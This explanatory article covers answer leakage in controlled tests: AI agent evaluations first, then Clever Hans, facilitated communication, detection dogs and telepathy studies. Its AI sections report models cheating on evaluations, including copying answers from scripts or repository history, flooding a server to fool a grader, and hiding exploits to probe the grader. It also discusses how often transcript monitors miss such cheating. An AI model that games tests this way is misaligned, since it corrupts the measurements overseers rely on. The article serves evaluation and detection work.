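# Finding answer leaks in controlled tests by listing every information channel

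## What is answer leakage, and what does a list of channels do?

Answer leakage occurs when information about a test's hidden answers reaches the subject (the person, animal or machine taking the test) by a route the evaluator did not mean to allow. It is a risk in every controlled test, where the evaluator hides the answers and restricts the subject's sources of information so that the score can be treated as a measure of ability. Psychologists encountered the problem when they tested clever animals and supposed telepaths, and evaluators of AI systems now encounter it regularly. A common response is to list every channel, meaning every route by which something that depends on the answers can affect what the subject does, and then deal with the channels one at a time.

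Suppose an evaluator locks the answer key in a safe and gives a subject a test of 100 questions with four options each. The subject scores 50. Blind guessing gives 25 on average and reaches 50 or more about once in 15 million attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. The subject may have known about a third of the answers and guessed the rest, or may have known nothing, seen a third of the key, and guessed the rest. Both would give the same score on average, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

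Locking up the answer key helps. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests AI models on datasets their developers cannot see, which keeps the test material out of the models' training data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But restricting access to the test material doesn't stop answers from leaking in other ways. The subject may have seen the same questions last year, or an invigilator who knows the answers may give one away by leaning forward.

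### The argument by elimination

The evaluator infers ability from a score of 50 by elimination. The score came from ability, chance, leakage or some mixture. Chance cannot account for it and leakage played no part, so ability contributed.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, state the general rule that a score is evidence of the ability a test measures only once the evaluator has ruled out each other way of producing it, using a separate indicator for each. Their paper is about using psychiatric terms for AI models, but they take the rule from clinical neuropsychology. A low score on a memory test may come from a memory impairment, poor concentration, a refusal to engage or deliberate failure. The score alone cannot distinguish between these, so neuropsychologists use separate checks. One is a recognition test with two options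 per item. A patient with no memory at all gets about half the items right by guessing, so a patient who scores far below half very probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

Chance is the easier alternative to exclude, because guessing follows a known distribution, provided the evaluator has the right guessing rate. If two of the four options on every question are absurd, a subject who knows nothing else guesses between the other two and averages 50 percent. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, call this weakness guessing vulnerability. In tasks built from published research, they found AI models that reported a p-value as "<0.05", as scientific papers often do, and passed without finishing the work.

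Unlike chance, leakage has no known distribution of scores. "The subject got the answers some other way" covers an open-ended set of hypotheses, and it predicts no particular score until someone specifies the way. The channel list is meant to specify the possible ways, turning a general suspicion into separate claims about, for example, the invigilator's posture, last year's paper or a reflection in the window. A channel is open if information can pass through it under the conditions of the test, and closed otherwise. For each channel, the evaluator can close it, test whether the subject relied on it, or work out the most information it could have carried. The evaluator then attributes whatever remains of the score above chance to ability. The method's main weakness is that this remainder also includes anything that came through an unlisted channel.

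A channel also differs from a single leak. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how AI systems that operate web browsers give away things they saw earlier, treats a leak as a property of one session and a channel as a property of the distribution over sessions. It adds that one matching choice does not establish a channel, since it may reflect a fixed preference. If the subject picks C on question 7 and the key has C there, the subject may simply like C. If the subject's choices shift when the evaluator changes the key, that would be evidence of a channel.

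### Agents, harnesses and transcripts

Much of the recent work on leakage concerns AI agents, which are AI models that act in repeated steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. In a typical test, the agent is given a software project with a bug. It opens files, runs commands and edits code, and a scoring program then checks whether the software passes a set of tests.

The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which gives the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls, from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. Each attempt produces a transcript of the model's outputs, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning.

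An agent has far more channels than a student at a desk, because any file it can open and any website it can reach may hold something that depends on the answers. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web, separates external leakage, in which the agent retrieves test answers or solutions online, from internal leakage, in which it draws on test material memorised in training. These are usually called search-time contamination and training contamination. They have to be detected in different ways, because a search leaves a tool call in the transcript, while a model that remembers an answer may write it down without looking anything up.

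### Exposure, use and effect

Having an answer within reach does not necessarily raise the subject's score. Suppose the invigilator leaves a sheet on the desk with the answers to ten of the 100 questions. The exposure is ten answers. The subject copies eight of them, so the use is eight. But the subject already knew five of those eight and would have had a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other three, so the expected effect is a gain of 2.25 points. An evaluator who deducted ten points because of the sheet would be taking off far too much.

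*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades a searching agent's exposure to a test by severity. At the mildest level, the search results contain links that reveal the test's name or a question's identifier. At the next level, the agent finds context, such as the article from which the test's author built the question, which can narrow the search a great deal. At the most serious level, the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer.

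Mohl and colleagues describe a task that asked the model GPT-5.4 to run three scripts in order and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The labels appeared in plain text in the plotting script. The model opened that script and took the labels from it, and according to the AI reviewer that flagged the case, it never ran the scripts. The human grader gave this a 3, the highest score on a severity scale where 1 means inconclusive signs, 2 means a clear flaw that does not seem to affect the validity of the result, and 3 means a flaw that changes whether the model passes.

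A transcript can show exposure to a leak and often use of it. Effect is harder to show because it depends on the score the same subject would have earned without the leak. *LeakScale* (2026) therefore calls for audits to include evidence of both exposure and consequence. It tests for consequence by manipulating a model's access to the test material and measuring the change in its score.

### Detecting a leak and bounding one

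Finding leaks gives an evaluator a lower bound on how many answers leaked. If the transcript shows the subject copying ten answers, at least ten leaked, and the rest of the score may or may not be clean. The argument by elimination needs an upper bound. If the evaluator can show that the only open channel could have carried at most four answers, most of a score of 50 stands regardless of what the subject tried.

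Official reports of cheating by AI models mostly give minimum rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an AI monitor read transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* presents the resulting rates as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss cases. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results, though its reviewers may also have missed cases.

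A search that finds no leaks can still give a kind of upper limit on the leak rate if the evaluator knows what share of leaks the search catches. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a leak and a human reviewer catches 80% of those. The reviewer then has a 4% chance of finding a leak in each transcript, and the probability of finding none in 75 transcripts is 0.96 to the power of 75, or just under 5%. So 75 clean transcripts are reasonable grounds for rejecting a leak rate of 5% or more. Mohl and colleagues arrive at this figure of about 75, and at about 120 for an automated scanner that catches only half the leaks.

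The calculation depends heavily on the catch rate, which differed between the researchers' two scanners. Of the cases of exposed answers that human graders identified, one scanner caught an estimated 70% and the other 42%, and the graders themselves may have missed some. A scanner also can't find leaks that never appear in a transcript, so the calculation gives an upper limit only on how often visible leaks occur. It doesn't cover a memorised answer that the model produces without comment.

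### Which routes count as leaks

Every test lets some information through on purpose, so the evaluator has to say which routes are illegitimate. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) drew the same distinction for predictive modelling in *Leakage in data mining*. They defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available", and based their account on an explicit statement of the modelling goal.

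An evaluator might test hacking skill by having an agent break into a deliberately vulnerable server. The evaluator will usually let the agent look up software manuals, as professionals do, but looking up a published solution to the same exercise would defeat the purpose of the test. The agent can get both over the same internet connection. If the test instead measured what the model remembers about the software, the manual would be a leak too.

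The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre within NIST, has had to draw this line in its own tests. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a cybersecurity prompt that used to restrict agents to the files and information provided. CAISI rewrote it to allow agents to download and inspect the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but forbid them to look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, while agents in cybersecurity tests can install software packages and reach an approved list of sites.

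CAISI generally uses the evaluator's intent to decide what counts as cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can meet this definition without breaking a rule, and even if it had no way of knowing that a solution was off limits. Intent matters because, according to NIST's *Background*, an unintended solution can mean that the test is not measuring what the evaluator thinks it is. Such solutions also distort comparisons, because they put models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage.

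AISI's definition puts more emphasis on the task's limits. It counts an action as cheating if the action is out of scope or explicitly disallowed, and if it is used to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. This suits an institute that also wants to know whether a model will stay within limits. For interpreting a score, CAISI's version seems better, since a copied answer raises the score just as much when no rule forbids copying. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 that had to add a data-import feature to the OpenLibrary software. The agent downloaded the project's public repository, searched the history for the change that added the feature, and checked out the finished files. It broke no explicit rule, and its score measured how well it could find and copy a public answer.

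Relying on intent is difficult because evaluators may not have worked out what they intend a test to measure. In one cybersecurity transcript that Mohl and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to recall a program's secret key from its training data and used it to pass. The human grader could not decide whether this was a violation or fair use of public knowledge. The answer depends on whether the test was about discovering the key or about breaking in with it, and an evaluator has to settle that before using a channel list to separate permitted routes from leaks.

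### Leakage and grader gaming

CAISI divides cheating into solution contamination, which is leakage in the sense used here, and grader gaming, in which a model gets a high mark from the scoring program without doing the task. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* illustrates both. In an example of contamination, an agent that has to fix an old bug can read the later fix in the project's stored history. In an example of grader gaming, GPT-4o had to use a particular vulnerability to send a server into an infinite loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted the result.

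In the second case, no information about the intended solution reached the agent, so an evaluator with a perfect list of channels would still have missed the problem. The evaluator has to examine the scoring rule instead. For tests like this, the argument by elimination has to include grader gaming as an alternative, along with chance and leakage. In the 100-question test, the equivalent is a subject who alters the mark sheet.

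The two can also occur together. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. The model attacked the grader to get information about the answers.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

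## How were the leaks behind Clever Hans and facilitated typing found?

Psychologists were tracing answer leaks long before anyone tested an AI agent, and their subjects left no transcripts to search. They mainly changed who knew the answer. If a subject's score drops sharply whenever a particular person doesn't know the answer, that person is probably the source, even if nobody has seen how the answer gets through. The best-documented early case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed able to do arithmetic.

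### The horse and the explanations on offer

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. The horse answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. He added fractions, gave the dates of weekdays and spelled words by tapping out each letter's row and place on the chart. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered some strangers when his owner was away, which made ordinary trickery hard to believe.

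In *Clever Hans* (1911), the English translation of his 1907 book, Pfungst lists the explanations people had proposed for the horse's answers. Some credited the horse with an enormous mechanical memory. Others suspected signals from von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat, his eyes or the hand he put into a pocket full of carrots. Still others proposed tone of voice, smell, body heat, electricity passing through the ground or N-rays, a supposed radiation from the working brain. Together these made a fairly long list of channels, but the people who proposed them had no agreed way of testing them.

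In September 1904 a commission of thirteen watched von Osten to find out whether he was using trickery. One member watched his head, another his eyes and others his hands, while the circus manager Paul Busch watched his behaviour as a whole. They saw no signals. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, a commission member, thought an unintentional sign was still possible. He expected something like a faint nasal whisper, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see a movement Busch had missed.

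### Hiding the answer from the questioner

Stumpf then began a longer investigation, and Pfungst, his co-worker, ran the experiments in October and November 1904. Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. If Hans could, he was able to think; otherwise, some outside stimulus was reaching him, and Pfungst would next have to find out through which of the horse's senses.

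For the reading test, Pfungst held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Trials in which nobody knew the answer alternated with, or came just before, trials in which the questioner did. Without this comparison, von Osten's supporters could have blamed Hans's failures on tiredness or confusion at the unfamiliar set-up.

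| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% correct (42 trials) | 8% correct (49 trials) |
| Picking out a named word in a row of placards | 100% correct (14 trials) | 0% correct (12 trials) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% correct (31 trials) | 10% correct (31 trials) |

Pfungst attributed the few correct answers in the right-hand column to chance. Hans also often tapped 3, which made up a sixth of his wrong answers to Pfungst, so he would sometimes be right when the answer was 3.

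Pfungst used the spelling test to trace the leak letter by letter. He learned the chart positions of only two letters, "a" and "s", and then asked Hans to spell "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans". The horse got "a" and "s" right and every other letter wrong. When Pfungst later looked up all the positions for three more words, Hans tapped the 32 numbers they required without a mistake.

### From the questioner to a movement of the head

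These results showed that Hans depended on the questioner, but not how the information reached him. Von Osten believed Hans could hear a question that the questioner merely spoke inwardly, and he had run experiments to prove it. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance by closing his nose and mouth, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he left a path for it, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated both sets of trials and got some correct answers with the path blocked. He did just as well when he didn't put the question even inwardly, so inner speech was not the channel. Von Osten had known which trials ought to fail, and his expectation had evidently affected his own behaviour, without his knowing it, and so the horse's.

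Hans could answer without being asked a question, so the cue had to come while he was tapping. To test whether he saw it, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square and stood to his right. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst separately counted 11 more trials in which Hans strained to look round and might have glimpsed the questioner.

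In an earlier series, von Osten had insisted on smaller blinders that stuck out at an angle, and in 39 of the 108 trials it was doubtful whether Hans could see. He answered 72% of these correctly, against 24% of the trials in which he apparently could not see. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones without vision, which raised Hans's score without vision to about 53% and made it seem that he wasn't getting the answers by sight. Partly closing a channel can therefore produce false evidence that the channel didn't matter.

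Popular accounts sometimes merge the blinder trials with the trials of informed and uninformed questioners. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for example, gives 89% and 6% as the results when von Osten did and did not know the answer. In the book, those are the results when the horse could and could not see the questioner. The trials of informed and uninformed questioners identify who held the answer, while the blinder trials identify which sense the horse used to get it.

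Pfungst eventually saw the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head moved at most a fifth of a millimetre. The critics who blamed the slouch hat were nearly right, because its wide brim enlarged the movement by about half.

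Two observers tested whether the questioner looked up before the horse stopped tapping or in response to its stopping. They started stopwatches on the same tap, and one stopped his watch when the questioner's head moved, the other when the horse withdrew its foot. With Pfungst himself and with Schillings, a zoologist who had learned to handle the horse, the head moved first in the great majority of trials. The evidence was weaker for von Osten, whose movements were harder to see. The observers recorded his head moving first more than half the time in only three of six series.

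Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results. When Pfungst stood fully upright, Hans didn't respond to any question, and when he stooped to write a note, Hans began tapping without being asked anything.

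He also varied the distance between questioner and horse. Hans responded accurately up to about three and a half metres, got only a third right between four and four and a half metres, and got none right beyond that. Von Osten ran most of these trials, believing they measured the horse's hearing.

### Pfungst in the horse's place

Pfungst played the horse's part in the laboratory to find out whether people other than the few in the courtyard made the same movement. Twenty-five people, some of them children of five or six, stood beside him one at a time and concentrated on a number. He tapped with his right hand until he thought he saw a closing signal. All but two of them made the same kind of involuntary movement, and none worked out what he was looking for. Twelve people concentrated on ideas such as "up", "left" or "yes", with four or six options each time, and Pfungst named the idea correctly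 in 73% of 350 trials. One woman in a related experiment thought she had witnessed telepathy, whose supporters would soon have to deal with similar cues.

Pfungst then measured the movements with three levers attached to a person's head, which recorded its motion on a rotating drum of smoked paper and could register a tenth of a millimetre. In forty records from four people, the final jerk averaged one millimetre. Two of the four knew nothing about the movement. Pfungst reacted to it in about 0.3 seconds, and he estimated the same reaction time for Hans.

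The laboratory work showed that honest people give such signals without knowing it and that an attentive observer can read them. The horse's success with questioners whom nobody suspected of fraud was therefore not evidence of his intelligence. Pfungst also needed the blinders and the deliberate movements to show that Hans used the signals.

### Two people with different answers in mind

Von Osten defended Hans against the uninformed trials by saying that the horse could sense when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and began to play games. An uninformed trial can't refute this, because removing the questioner's knowledge also removes his confidence, and either change could lower the score.

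Pfungst and Stumpf ran another test that avoids this problem. They stood together to the right of the horse, each thinking of a different number. In ten trials Hans always tapped Pfungst's number, whether it was the larger or the smaller. He tapped 8 when Stumpf thought of 5 and Pfungst of 8, and 4 when Stumpf thought of 7 and Pfungst of 4. When Stumpf thought of 6 and Pfungst of nothing in particular, Hans went on to 35, apparently waiting for a signal. After Pfungst walked away, Hans tapped 6 for Stumpf. Both men knew their own numbers, so Hans could not have been sensing a questioner's ignorance, and his answer showed which man he was following.

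The horse's mistakes also suggested that he was taking cues from the questioner. When asked to fetch a cloth of a given colour from a row, Hans often brought the wrong one, and in 73% of von Osten's 63 recorded failures it was the cloth next to the right one. The colours he confused had nothing in common. He was walking in the direction von Osten faced, and neighbouring cloths lay in nearly the same direction.

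Seven recorded cases seem to suggest that Hans didn't depend on the questioner, because he answered correctly when the questioner was mistaken. Count zu Castell, who had practised with the horse, once asked him the date, believing it was the 7th. Hans tapped 8, which was correct. Such cases did more for the horse's reputation than anything else. Pfungst attributed four of the seven, with varying confidence, to lapses of concentration that made the questioner move one or two taps late. If the questioner expects a number that is one too low, a signal one tap late produces the right answer. Pfungst had independent evidence that such delays were common. When Schillings asked 40 questions on a day when he was nervous and easily distracted, 40% of the answers were one too high. The explanation came after the event and the records are sparse, but a horse that could correct his questioners should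 have done far better on the cards that only he could see.

### Who was typing?

Facilitated communication raises the same problem with much more at stake. A person who cannot speak types while a helper, called the facilitator, supports their hand or arm. Rosemary Crossley introduced the method at DEAL, an Australian centre, for clients whose physical difficulties made sign language and standard communication aids hard to use. Douglas Biklen brought it to the United States. Supporters took the typed messages as evidence of unsuspected abilities, including in people diagnosed with intellectual disability.

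The typed text can't show who composed it, because two people have their hands at the keyboard and the facilitator usually knows what a sensible reply would be. *A Study of Facilitated Communication in Virginia* (Virginia Department of Rehabilitative Services, 1994), a report to the state's governor and legislature, has one appendix of writings by users of the method and another that reviews the research studies. Only the studies could show who composed the writings, however fluent they are.

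One of the first American experiments was *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication* (1993), by Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz. According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, they set out to understand and validate the authorship of the messages. Participants had to name or describe a picture by typing, under three conditions. In one, the facilitator supported the typing but didn't know what the picture showed. In another, the participant typed without help. In the third, both people saw pictures at the same time, sometimes the same and sometimes different.

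The participants could not do the task without a facilitator's help. When the participant and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture. The researchers concluded that the facilitators were unknowingly determining what was typed.

Suppose the participant sees a cup and the facilitator sees a key. If the typed word is "key", it matches a picture the participant couldn't see, which points to the facilitator as the source. Chance is easy to exclude. With ten equally likely pictures, a typed label would match the facilitator's picture by luck one time in ten, and would do so five times in a row about once in 100,000 attempts. If the facilitator had instead seen nothing and the typing was nonsense, an evaluator would know only that something had gone wrong. The participant might have been upset or unable to name a cup, or the facilitator might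 have been too unsure of herself to give steady support.

The result shows that the words typed on those trials came from the facilitators, which undermines any inference from the typed words to the participants' abilities. It doesn't show that the participants understood nothing or had nothing to say. It also doesn't show how the facilitators steered the typing, whether by pushing the participant's hand or by holding it back from some keys.

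### Does testing spoil the performance?

Defenders of facilitated communication reply that testing itself disrupts performance. A person who has difficulty communicating may become anxious when someone demands proof, or may resent the distrust and stop cooperating. This concern is reasonable whenever someone fails a test, and a simple blind trial can't rule it out.

The conflicting pictures come much closer to doing so. If anxiety had blocked the typing, it should have done so whichever picture the facilitator had seen. Instead, participants tested in front of the same experimenters produced recognisable, correctly spelled labels for the facilitator's picture. A defender would have to claim that anxiety stops participants from naming the picture they can see but not the one only the facilitator can see. A nervous participant may well give way to pressure from the facilitator's hand, but then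 the facilitator is still choosing the word.

Other researchers have hidden information from facilitators with screens, earphones and blindfolds. They have also used message passing, in which the participant learns something while the facilitator is absent and then tries to type it with the facilitator's help. This is more like ordinary conversation than naming pictures is, so the complaint about testing applies less to it. Many such studies found that users failed to type the right message when the facilitator lacked the information.

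Von Osten's admirers could make a similar complaint, that the experiments had ruined the horse's ability to think. In his December 1904 report, which Pfungst reprints, Stumpf answered that Hans was still solving decimal fractions and giving calendar dates for his owner as brilliantly as ever. This shows that the horse could still perform, but the alternating trials are better evidence, because Hans failed and succeeded on the same cards within moments, and the only planned difference was what the questioner knew.

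### False information for dog handlers

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) applied the idea to detection dogs by giving handlers false information about where scents were. The false location serves the same purpose as the facilitator's picture. A dog is trained to signal that it has found its target, and the handler reports this signal as an alert. If handlers report alerts where there is no scent, and those reports cluster where the experimenters said the scent would be, the handlers' beliefs are influencing the results.

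Those beliefs can enter the results in two ways, both mentioned in the introduction to *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*. A handler may unintentionally cue the dog to alert, as von Osten cued Hans, or may call an alert when the dog has not given one. The second is plausible because, as handlers explained in *Insights from the field*, a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous, and they have to judge it from their experience of that animal. You can't tell which happened from the handler's report, so someone who doesn't know what the handler believes would have to score the dog's behaviour, perhaps from video. If the dog gave no alert, the leak ran directly from the handler's belief to the score.

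Bringing in a different handler who knows nothing about the search can change the score for reasons other than what the handler knows. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs worked with two handlers, and three of the dogs would not work for the second one. The dogs were also distracted more of the time with that handler, and the more distracted they were, the fewer targets they found. About forty people got some response from Hans, but at first only von Osten and Schillings could get one reliably, and Pfungst had to befriend the horse before he could question him properly. A cleaner comparison keeps the same handler or questioner throughout and changes only what that person knows.

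All these designs require the experimenter to suspect a particular person of knowing the answer and to vary what that person knows, so they can go wrong if someone else knows it too. When Pfungst tested the horse's knowledge of the calendar with 14 dates whose weekdays the questioner didn't know, Hans got four right. The horse's keeper was standing nearby, and he later said he had known the weekdays for those four dates, which were easy to work out because they were only a week or so away. When the experimenters moved on to more distant dates, the keeper no longer knew the answers and Hans stopped getting them right.

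## What did telepathy experiments show about listing every normal channel?

Pfungst could test the horse with questioners who didn't know the answer. A telepathy experimenter can't rely on this check, because the experiment needs a sender who knows the answer and tries to convey it to a receiver by thought alone. The experimenter instead has to close every ordinary channel from sender to receiver. If the receiver still scores above chance, the experimenter attributes the excess to telepathy.

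Definitions of extrasensory perception (ESP) depend on ruling out normal channels. Rao (1987) describes ESP as acquiring information that is shielded from the senses, and a report from the US National Academies defines it as gathering information without known sensory mechanisms. Neither definition implies how ESP should behave, such as whether it should weaken with distance. A high score therefore has no feature that identifies it as ESP, and the case for ESP rests on excluding chance, fraud and every normal channel. Parapsychologists and their critics have argued about those channels since the nineteenth century.

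### Guessing cards

In the 1930s J. B. Rhine and his colleagues at Duke University tested ESP with packs of 25 cards, five each of five symbols. Someone who guesses blindly gets about five right per pack. The Duke group found eight people who seemed to do better and tested them over thousands of trials. Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimental Parapsychology*, which gives the parapsychologists' view, says that in such a test no sensory information about the cards may reach the subject, and the subject must have no way to infer even one card.

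The second requirement is easy to overlook. If the experimenter reveals each card after the guess, a subject who has kept count will know the last card for certain, without having seen or heard anything improper.

Critics found many ways Rhine's tests could have failed the first requirement. In many tests, the cards lay face up behind a small wooden shield, so the subject might see a symbol reflected in the sender's glasses or eyes. Subjects could make out some symbols from the backs of the cards, where the printing had left slight indentations. They could also see and hear the experimenter, whose expression or breathing might change at the right symbol. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, psychologists had described "unconscious whispering" by 1895, decades before Rhine's tests, and had used parabolic sound reflectors to show that senders could give auditory cues without realising it.

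Distance removes most of these channels, but not all. In the Turner–Ownbey series, sender and receiver were 250 miles apart. Both were meant to post their records straight to Rhine, but one sent hers to the other, who could then have changed her own to match. When they repeated the experiment and Rhine received both records, the scores fell to about chance.

Lucien Warner and Mildred Raible locked their subject in a room with a switch that worked a signal light elsewhere. He got 93 of 250 cards right, against the 50 expected from guessing. Critics noticed that he could vary how long the light stayed on, so he could have used it to request particular symbols. Some symbols also came up far more often than good shuffling would produce. If he did signal this way, information passed from him to whoever handled the cards, and a list of routes from the cards to the subject would have missed it.

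Most of these criticisms showed that a channel was open, but not that anyone had used it. The magician Milbourne Christopher went further, claiming that Rhine could find no high scorers once he had tightened his precautions. At Princeton, W. S. Cox ran 25,064 trials with 132 people and found no evidence of ESP. Both results are what one would expect if the high scores had depended on the conditions at Duke, though neither identifies a particular leak.

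### Cues in the remote-viewing transcripts

In the 1970s, Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff of the Stanford Research Institute studied what they called remote viewing. A viewer in the laboratory described a place that a colleague was visiting, and a judge later tried to match the transcript of each session to the right site. Their 1976 paper, *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances*, reported that distance made little difference to the results. Clever Hans failed when the questioner stood too far away, which is consistent with his relying on a visual cue. A score that doesn't change with distance could come from ESP, since nobody knows how ESP should behave, but it could also come from a leak somewhere other than between the site and the viewer.

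The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann tried to repeat the work in a series of 35 studies. Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, reported that their results did not support Targ and Puthoff's conclusions. They then looked for the source of the original scores and found it in the transcripts. Some had the session date at the top of the page, and in others someone mentioned an earlier session, for instance by referring to yesterday's two targets. The judge also had a list of the sites in the exact order the experimenters had used them.

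Suppose there are nine sites. If someone in a session mentions yesterday's two targets, that session can't be the first or second, so the judge can cross off the first two sites on the list. This raises the chance of guessing the right site from one in nine to one in seven. If every page carries a date, the judge can match all nine transcripts without reading the descriptions. By luck, a judge would match all nine about once in 360,000 attempts.

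The experimenters had taken care to isolate the viewer, but these cues reached the judge, whose matches made up the score. The viewer might have learned nothing about the sites. Shuffling the judge's list would have made the dates useless without anyone having to find and delete them. But it would not have dealt with every cue. If a viewer mentions having been at the marina the day before, the judge can rule out the marina for that transcript whatever order the list is in.

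Marks did the judge's job himself to test whether the cues could have produced the scores. Using only the cues, without visiting any of the sites, he matched some of the transcripts with complete accuracy. This showed that the cues could have produced the scores, but not that the original judges had relied on them. Still, judges asked to find the best match were very unlikely to have ignored a date.

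Puthoff and Targ were often asked for their transcripts and always refused, according to an article from the Center for Inquiry (1982). The article acknowledges that researchers may have lost their data or may need to keep it secret, but argues that refusing without such a reason suggests the data don't support the claim. Marks and Kammann eventually got copies of the transcripts from the judge.

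Charles Tart, Puthoff and Targ replied in *Nature* in 1980 that they had edited the transcripts of one experiment to remove the cues and had them judged again, and the matches were still better than chance. This was the right kind of test, because a score that stays above chance after a channel is closed can't have depended on that channel. But its value depended on how thoroughly they had edited the transcripts, and critics couldn't check that until the edited versions became available in July 1985. Marks and Christopher Scott reported in *Nature* in 1986 that cues remained, so the editing had only partly closed the channel. According to Marks, the scores fell to chance once the cues were removed.

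### Choosing one picture from four

By the 1970s many parapsychologists thought card guessing was too dull to bring out ESP and looked for conditions closer to dreaming. They settled on the ganzfeld, from the German for "total field". *Does Psi Exist?* (Bem and Honorton, 1994) describes the usual procedure. The receiver reclines in a soundproofed room with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes, a red light shining on them and white noise playing through headphones. A sender in another room concentrates on a randomly chosen picture or film clip, the target. For about 30 minutes the receiver describes aloud whatever comes to mind. The receiver then looks at four pictures or clips, one of them the target, and rates how well each fits those impressions. The session counts as a hit if the target gets the highest rating, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

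The isolation makes it hard for anything to reach the receiver during the half hour, but the receiver comes out of it before choosing. An experimenter who knows the target could then steer the ratings. If the receiver is given the same picture the sender held, it may have fingerprints or smudges, or still be warm. Carrying the pictures between rooms creates further opportunities for leaks. A second, untouched copy of each set removes the handling cues, but according to Charles Honorton, the leading ganzfeld researcher, only 36% of the early studies used one.

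Ray Hyman, a psychologist and critic of parapsychology, examined 42 ganzfeld studies from 1974 to 1981. He sorted their flaws into twelve categories, six statistical and six procedural. The procedural ones included poor randomisation, poor security, inadequate documentation and possible sensory leakage. Every study had at least one flaw, and more than half failed to guard against sensory leakage. He argued that the flaws could account for the results.

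Honorton published his own analysis alongside Hyman's in 1985. He applied the same statistical test to each of the 28 studies that reported their number of hits. Twenty-three had scored above chance, 12 of them significantly. The test gave each study a z score, which measures how far a result lies from chance in standard deviations. Honorton added up the z scores and divided by the square root of the number of studies. The combined score was 6.60, and chance alone would produce a score at least that high about once in 50 billion tries. The average hit rate was about 35%.

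To see whether leakage was responsible, Honorton compared studies with and without the suspected flaws. If handling cues had raised the scores, the studies that used only one set of pictures should have done better than the others. They didn't, and the combined z score without them was still 4.35. Hyman also found no correlation between weak security against leakage and a study's success. They disagreed about randomisation, where Hyman found a correlation between flaws and success and Honorton didn't. Bem and Honorton report that four outside statisticians and psychologists sided with Honorton, but concede that nobody had rated the flaws without knowing the studies' results.

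Honorton's comparison is good evidence against the claim that fingerprints explain the results. It is weaker evidence against leakage in general, because a study with duplicate pictures could have leaked another way. The ratings also came largely from written reports, and Carl Sargent's work in Cambridge shows how much a report can differ from what happens in the laboratory.

Adrian Parker and Nils Wiklund checked 49 ganzfeld reports for major flaws and found Sargent's among the cleanest. In 1979 the psychologist Susan Blackmore visited his laboratory and watched 13 sessions, six of which were hits. Parker's Psi Encyclopedia entry, *Ganzfeld*, reprints the summary of her account. She considered sensory leakage, error, cheating and ESP as explanations, and concluded that the design effectively ruled out leakage. But she saw several departures from the procedure, mostly in the randomisation.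 In one session, by her account, Sargent did the randomising when he should not have, then came in during the judging and pushed the receiver towards picture B, which was the target. She also reported a mistake in adding up the ratings for that session, which favoured B.

Sargent didn't deny what she had seen but called her conclusions wrong and prejudiced, and his colleagues put the departures down to random error. Psi Encyclopedia describes the question of fraud as unresolved. Whatever the explanation, a channel that the written design rules out may still be open during the experiment, and a critic who works from the published report will wrongly mark it as closed.

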